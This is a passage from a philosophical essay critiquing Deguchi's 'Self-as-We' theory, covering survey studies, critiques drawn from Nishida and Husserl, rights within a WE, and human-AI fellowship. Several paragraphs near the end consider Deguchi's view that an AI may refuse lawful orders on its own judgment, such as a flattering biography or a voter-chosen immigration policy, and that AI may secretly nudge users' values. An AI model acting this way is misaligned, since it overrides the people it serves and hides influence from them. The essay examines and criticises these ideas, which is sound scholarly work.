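- Murata, Watanabe and Deguchi asked the original 559 respondents about their mood during Japan's COVID-19 state of emergency in spring 2020. Among the 364 who took part in team activities, one extra point on the "we-oriented" part went with about 1.7 fewer points on a 60-point depression scale. There was no such link among the rest. The authors warn that the cause may run the other way, since depressed people may avoid company.
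- In *「われわれとしての自己観」とコミュニケーション* (2022) ("The view of self as we, and communication"), Nakatani, Murata and colleagues had 40 women plan a travel service online in groups of four. The more "we-oriented" participants were more satisfied with the discussion (a correlation of 0.39, from 36 of the women).
- The largest study is by Tsuchiya, Akahori and colleagues, in *働く場に対するSelf-as-We評価と従業員の属性の関係* ("How Self-as-We ratings of the workplace relate to employees' attributes"). They analysed the answers of 81,622 NTT employees, who rated their workplaces on seven statements in December 2022. Average scores rose with rank, from 3.65 out of 5 for ordinary staff to 3.99 for executives and heads of units.

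The last result fits poorly with the "anarchism effect", because the people at the top of the hierarchy were the most likely to describe their team as a body of fellows. They may just enjoy work more. NTT had also written Self-as-We into its sustainability charter a year earlier, so senior staff may have known which answers the company hoped for. The company now offers the scale to other teams as an aid to well-being on its page *Measurement tools*.

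### Nishida and the lack of a metaphysics

Deguchi calls his approach "metaphysical minimalism". He wants his theory to work whether a WE is an abstract object, a sum of its parts or only a useful device for explaining actions. This is reasonable when the question is how actions come about, but harder to accept once the WE is the self. If the WE is only an explanatory device, so is the self, and if it is an abstract object like a set, it is hard to see how it could perform an action such as riding a bicycle.

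Two contributors to the 2025 special issue argue that this restraint leaves Deguchi's theory weaker than Nishida's. For Nishida, the world in which people act comes before any division into subject and object, and an individual becomes an "I" only by recognising another person as "thou". He took this to be a real contradiction, in the self and in the world. The critics find nothing comparable in Deguchi, because none of his four layers is in fundamental tension with the whole, as Kant's autonomous subject would be. So if the "I" and the WE conflict, they argue, Deguchi can only treat the "I" as a fiction.

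The best reply is that the second layer isn't a fiction. Deguchi thinks the separateness of the aching me is an illusion, but he doesn't say the ache is one. A rower with bleeding hands has a good reason to resist what the crew is doing, and I ∈ WE allows for this without contradiction.

Deguchi can also defend assuming less than Nishida does. He knows Nishida's system well, having modelled it himself using dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. The critics grant that anyone can check Deguchi's incapability thesis against ordinary experience, whereas Nishida begins from an intuition that is hard to examine. A reader who thinks that no contradiction is true could not accept Nishida's starting point. Still, this defends Deguchi's theory of action better than his theory of the self, since someone who says that the self *is* the WE needs to give some account of what sort of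 thing the WE is.

### Husserl's primal "I"

Another contributor draws on the *Ur-Ich*, or "primal I", in the late work of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies experience from the first-person point of view. A person must already live in a world shared with others to think of themselves as one among many, but that world always appears from somebody's point of view. The philosopher Shigeru Taguchi therefore reads the primal "I" as neither one ego among many nor a single great ego above them.

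The contributor connects this with a "pre-subjective" self that exists in relation to others before it thinks of itself as a separate "I". Korean speakers, for example, say "our husband" when they mean "my husband". The Borromean rings from knot theory serve as a model. No two of the three rings are linked directly, but all three hold together until one is removed.

The contributor offers all this in support of the WE-turn, but it can also serve as an objection. Deguchi starts with separate agents and asks which of them an action requires. If being with others comes before being a separate "I", he should not start with separate agents, and a list of the necessary ones cannot constitute a "we".

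Deguchi can answer that he is asking who performs an action, which an account of how togetherness arises in experience doesn't settle. His WE also includes gravity and dead inventors, with whom nobody shares an experience. The rings don't refute him either, since they show that this kind of mutual dependence is possible without contradiction. But they don't show that people depend on each other in this way, and if one of three friends dies, the other two may well stay friends.

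But on this answer, a multi-agent system counts as a WE only if it includes an "I", so there must be a first-person point of view before there can be a WE. The objection does little to weaken the claim that the WE acts, but it makes it harder to see why the WE, which has no point of view of its own, should be the self.

The disagreement is over whether acting is enough to make something a self if it experiences nothing. Deguchi could point out that a person in dreamless sleep is still a self, but a sleeper can wake up, and Deguchi holds that a WE cannot be conscious even in principle. If the cyclist falls and breaks a wrist, the system that was riding no longer exists, and the cyclist is the one in pain. If a self is whatever acts, the system was the self and the cyclist was only a member of it, but if a self is someone who can be hurt, Deguchi came closer to describing it when he wrote about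 the aching me.

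## What follows for values and for relations with AI

Deguchi extends the WE-turn to values by arguing that they belong to whoever acts or lives. Since he treats a whole life as one long joint action, "my life" becomes "our life", as he put it in his January 2023 talk. He expects most people to agree that well-being is a quality of a life, even though they disagree about what it is, and concludes that it belongs to the WE. Whoever does an action is responsible for its results, so responsibility shifts to the WE too, as do rights, which Deguchi regards as the counterpart of responsibility.

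A WE has no mind, so it can have well-being only if well-being doesn't depend at all on how a life feels.

The step to responsibility implies that a person may share responsibility even for a murder that a stranger committed, and Deguchi accepts this. He denies that it spreads blame too widely, because the shares have different weights and the heaviest normally falls on the person whose body did the killing. Everyone else has a duty to make such killings less likely, for example by reducing poverty or the number of weapons, much as citizens prepare for natural disasters.

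This partly answers the worry that shared responsibility lets individuals off, since the murderer still carries most of the blame. But if someone shoves a bystander into an old man, the person who shoved is to blame, even though the bystander's body does the damage. Deguchi allows for exceptions, but the obvious explanation of this one is that the person who shoved meant to do it and had control. The weights then depend on the same things an individualist would look at.

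A murder also requires a victim, so by Deguchi's test of membership, the victim belongs to the WE that did the killing and shares responsibility for it. Deguchi could set the victim's share at zero, but then belonging to a WE wouldn't be enough to make someone responsible for what it does.

### Freedom as softening

Deguchi defines freedom as escape from a bad constraint, and thinks traditions disagree about which constraints are bad. In the Western tradition of autonomy, the bad constraint is having one's decisions determined by others. Buddhists have worried about limits on what a person can do, and Daoists about rules that govern how a person does it. Deguchi adds the constraint of belonging to a "hard" WE, which shuts outsiders out and presses its members to conform. Freedom then means "softening" the WE. Individuals still have their own freedom, which is to belong to a soft WE and help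 soften the one they are in.

In his March 2024 slides, he equates freedom in this sense with both moral goodness and well-being, and calls the result "neo-romanticism". Equating them is too simple, because if famine strikes an open and fair-minded village, the villagers may treat each other as well as before but lose their well-being.

### Good and bad WEs

Deguchi doesn't think a society built on the WE-turn would be a utopia. His examples of a hard WE include the state in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and a capitalist society that cares only about efficiency.

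In the 2026 slides, Deguchi focuses on who occupies the centre of a WE. A person or group occupies it by making the other members serve its interests and values one-sidedly. A dictator does this in a state, a privileged group may do it in a society, and humans do it when they treat everything else as a means to their own ends. For Deguchi, a good WE leaves its centre empty, although some members' interests may still take priority.

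Deguchi bases this rule on the fact that an action needs all its members. But plantation owners knew that the harvest depended on the people they enslaved, and enslaved them for that reason. To condemn the plantation, Deguchi needs a moral premise about how to treat those one depends on, which his argument about action doesn't provide.

Deguchi's use of "WE" has also shifted. The WE that rides a bicycle contains exactly what the ride requires, so it can't welcome newcomers or turn foreigners away. But in 2023 he said a good WE has fluid boundaries and keeps expanding, which makes sense for a nation or a club. The idea of an occupied centre fits his original definition better, because even in a single action some members can make others serve them.

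### Duties and rights

Deguchi's ethics in the 2026 slides proceeds in four steps:

1. A WE has a duty to make itself better, and it can only do so through its members. Every member therefore has a duty to improve the WE.
2. "Active" members, such as humans, have moral awareness and a will. They must behave well and make good use of the "passive" members, which include animals, plants, stones and present-day AI. Passive members have only a duty to be used for good ends.
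3. Passive members depend entirely on others to fulfil their duty, while active members depend on others in part, since nobody can do a good deed alone. Deguchi treats this as a difference of degree and concludes that every member is a moral agent.
4. Every moral agent deserves moral consideration, and the most basic consideration takes the form of rights. Every member therefore has some rights.

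The third step is the least convincing. If someone throws a stone through a window, there is nothing the stone should have done differently. Only the thrower has a duty to use it well. Without a duty, the stone isn't a moral agent, so Deguchi's argument gives it no rights. He could defend its rights more directly, as the conservationist Aldo Leopold did for soil and water, but he wants to include artefacts as well.

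Deguchi arranges the members of a We like the rings of a tree trunk. Members nearer the middle have fuller rights and normally prevail in a conflict with those further out. Members of the same ring should look for a common interest. At present only humans are in the innermost ring, next to the empty centre, because they are active moral agents. Deguchi says an AI that became one should join them.

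But a newborn baby isn't an active moral agent. The best protection Deguchi offers it comes from his 2023 argument about wicked people. He said they should keep their priority because upbringing or illness may have left them unable to act morally, and ignoring their interests would be too harsh a punishment for this. The same reasoning would protect the baby as a human who lacks moral agency, which looks like the favouritism towards one's own species that Deguchi rejects.

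Members of the outermost ring have only the right not to be thrown away without a special reason. Owners become temporary keepers, who must reuse or recycle things that still work. In 2023 Deguchi's special reasons included the arrival of a better product, so an old computer would have had little protection. His 2026 examples are narrower, in that the thing is beyond repair or using it harms society or the environment.

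A critic in the 2025 special issue objects that Deguchi largely ignores animals, and that such a right would stop people from eating cows, pigs and chickens. The 2026 slides do mention animals, and Deguchi reserves the outermost ring for things without consciousness or pain, which suggests that animals belong further in than stones. The right might allow meat if food counts as a special reason, but raising an animal for slaughter seems about as one-sided as a relationship can be.

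Rights also need enforcement. Deguchi regards state power as bad in principle, because it works only if the state can overpower people who can't push back. He would keep it as a last resort and rely first on "mutual grooming", named after the way monkeys calm each other. Among humans, this includes small talk, kind words, shared meals and singing, and it may draw an agitated person back into the group before they harm anyone. Deguchi accepts that someone has to use force when grooming fails. But a police officer who stops an assault seems to be doing something good, so a relationship can be one-sided without being bad.

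### The "totalitarian WE"

The same critic argues that Deguchi's theory leads to a "totalitarian WE", Deguchi's own term for what he opposes. The critic quotes him as saying that every member has a duty to avoid it, but argues that he creates the danger himself by treating the WE as existing before the "I" and having authority over it. A duty on everyone to improve the WE could then become totalitarian too. The critic would rather start from "i-ing", a process in which people continually form and change together, than assume a WE in advance.

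Part of this objection doesn't apply to Deguchi's view. In the 2025 paper, he avoids any commitment to the WE as an entity and denies that the "I" dissolves into it. The duty he describes also includes resisting exclusion and pressure to conform, so a regime that demanded obedience in the name of the WE would violate it. Still, rulers of every kind say they are improving their societies, and Deguchi doesn't say who should decide whether they are right.

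Deguchi also has more trouble with the critic's questions about victims. The critic asks whether someone whom a totalitarian WE persecutes must help to improve it, and whether a woman whose husband beats her shares a duty to make the household better. The critic says that Deguchi varies responsibility by position but gives everyone the same moral duty. The 2026 slides do vary the duty, but only according to whether a member has moral awareness and a will, which both the victim and the abuser have. Deguchi would need to make the duty depend on power and guilt as well, and to allow a victim simply to leave.

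### Humans and AI as fellows

Deguchi's model for relations with AI is fellowship. He contrasts it with the "master-slave model", which he associates with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves". He also rejects a gentler version, in which a virtuous owner treats the machine with consideration, because the service would still go only one way. In his model, AI must not become the master either.

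In 2023 Deguchi described fellows as "co-adventurers", who share the risks of a joint action and expect to share its results equally. It is unclear how this applies to present-day AI, which he describes as having no consciousness or feelings. Such an AI loses nothing if the action fails, and it has no interests for humans to serve in return. The model is clearer about what people may do with AI than about how people and AI could be partners.

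Under the 2026 version, humans must keep the final say, but they may make decisions together with AI, as they do with family or colleagues. If the AI has brainwashed them or made them dependent on it, their agreement doesn't count. AI should also help people live consistently over the long term, recover from setbacks and stay interested in others. Deguchi therefore objects to AI that traps users in conversation, and favours AI that sometimes tells them to ask another person. This limits his proposal that AI should take part in mutual grooming by chatting with people every day.

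Suppose a dictator orders an AI to search private messages for critics and list them for arrest. The dictator, the police, the engineers, the AI and the critics all belong to the WE that carries out the purge, with the dictator at its centre. Deguchi compares his model with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey humans unless this would harm someone. The AI would refuse to write the list under either model. But if the dictator asked only for a flattering biography, an Asimov robot might have to write it, while Deguchi's AI could refuse because the book would make the WE more oppressive. In 2023 Deguchi said the AI could refuse such orders even if the human members had gladly embraced totalitarianism.

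By 2026 Deguchi held that AI has a duty to stop such misuse and that people must design and operate it accordingly. Since he counts today's AI as passive, this duty must fall on the people. If the AI writes the list anyway, it becomes a "bad AI" and loses its right not to be discarded, so someone may switch it off or scrap it. Deguchi calls this punishment and notes that it doesn't require building machines that can suffer. But it is more like recalling a faulty product, because losing this right won't deter a machine that doesn't care about it, and the dictator can install another copy.

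Deguchi reports that Bryson held her view partly because people might escape responsibility by treating robots as moral subjects. This case shows why that matters, because scrapping the AI has no consequences for the dictator or the engineers. The dictator could also claim that an AI that refuses orders is broken beyond repair, and use that as the special reason for discarding it.

In a democracy, voters may choose a strict immigration policy that its opponents consider exclusionary. If an AI refused to help carry it out, the AI or its designers would overrule the voters on a disputed question. The human right to a final say doesn't settle whether the AI should refuse, because Deguchi ties that right to decisions that seriously affect a person's own body.

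Deguchi also disagrees with Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, about how far AI may influence people. Verbeek's example is an app that estimates calories from photographs of food and may gradually lead its users to see meals only as a matter of health. Deguchi takes Verbeek to hold that machines must not undermine people's freedom to shape their own values. Deguchi instead argues that AI should join humans in softening the WE, and in 2023 he concluded that it may nudge people if it does this. An app that secretly made its users more tolerant would then be acceptable to Deguchi but not to Verbeek. The 2026 rule against brainwashing excludes the worst cases but does not settle milder ones.

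In the March 2024 slides, Deguchi also considers AI that behaves like a person. He argues that a moral agent must be able to do wrong and choose not to, so a machine that can only do good is not a moral agent but a "moral vending machine". An AI that had this ability and also feared its own death would have the same rights and duties as a human, including the right to own property and vote. But Deguchi thinks people shouldn't create such AI until they can bring it up responsibly. He argues that people have a right to have children, but no right to build artefacts they can't control.

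### Two answers to human unemployment

Deguchi's first answer to "human unemployment" is that people shouldn't base their self-worth on intellect. He thinks AI that outthinks people needn't damage their self-respect, just as cars that outrun them didn't. However advanced AI becomes, everyone remains indispensable to a WE because nobody can act alone.

Oxygen is indispensable to a bicycle ride, but nobody thinks this gives it dignity. Deguchi can reply that only an "I" makes the system a WE, but then awareness sets a person apart from oxygen, and the inability to act alone doesn't explain a person's dignity. Being necessary isn't always a source of pride either, since a victim is necessary to a murder. People who want to feel needed usually want somebody to care whether they are there, which a WE can't do. Deguchi is right that worth needn't depend on being the cleverest, but anyone who loves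 a baby already knows this, so the WE-turn isn't needed to establish it.

His second answer is that humans and AI will always need each other to correct their biases. It relies on the principle of measurement he started with in his 2026 talk. Nobody can detect a method's systematic error by using that method alone, but scientists who measured the speed of light in several ways found that the results consistently disagreed. Deguchi says scientists solve this problem by using many different methods, treating the methods' biases as random errors spread evenly around the true value, and taking roughly the average.

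Deguchi suggests that when it comes to thinking, humans may be too attached to their own point of view, while current AI may make everything too average. If they work separately, compare their results and settle on something in between, their biases should cancel out. Deguchi says this will remain true however far AI surpasses humans, as long as the two are different.

But difference alone isn't enough. Suppose a person and an AI estimate the same quantity, each is equally likely to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The average of their answers is then more accurate than the AI's answer only if the person's typical error (root mean square) is less than √3, or about 1.7, times the AI's. If the person's typical error is ten times the AI's, the average's typical error is about five times the AI's.

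They could instead give more weight to the better estimate. If their errors were independent, the person's answer would then always help, but only slightly. In the same example, the person's answer should get about 1% of the weight, which would reduce the AI's typical error by about 0.5%.

Even this small benefit disappears if their errors are too strongly correlated. Let *r* be the AI's typical error divided by the person's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Moving towards the person's answer can help only if *ρ* < *r*. In the example *r* is 0.1, so if the correlation is higher than that, any compromise is worse than the AI's own answer. As AI improves, *r* falls, and the person's errors have to be less correlated with the AI's for their answer to be of any use.

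Deguchi recognises part of this problem. He says an AI too much like humans would share their bias, so he rejects defining AI by its resemblance to people, an idea he attributes to Alan Turing. But AI that learns from human writing may also pick up human errors. Deguchi himself gave the example in 2023 of an AI that learns racial prejudice from human behaviour. His interest in AI with inner conflicts and a fear of death is also hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will stay different from us.

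The check doesn't have to come from humans either. The principle calls for many different methods, and AI systems built in different ways might expose each other's mistakes. To show that humans are indispensable, Deguchi would have to show that all AI systems share some bias that humans don't have.

He could defend a more modest claim, because a disagreement can be useful even when compromising isn't. If a doctor and an AI disagree about an X-ray, the hospital can order another scan, which may reveal that the AI was wrong. This is worth doing as long as the doctor catches enough of the AI's mistakes to justify the extra scans. But doctors may not always catch enough, and a few experts might be able to do all the checking, leaving everyone else little reason to feel needed.
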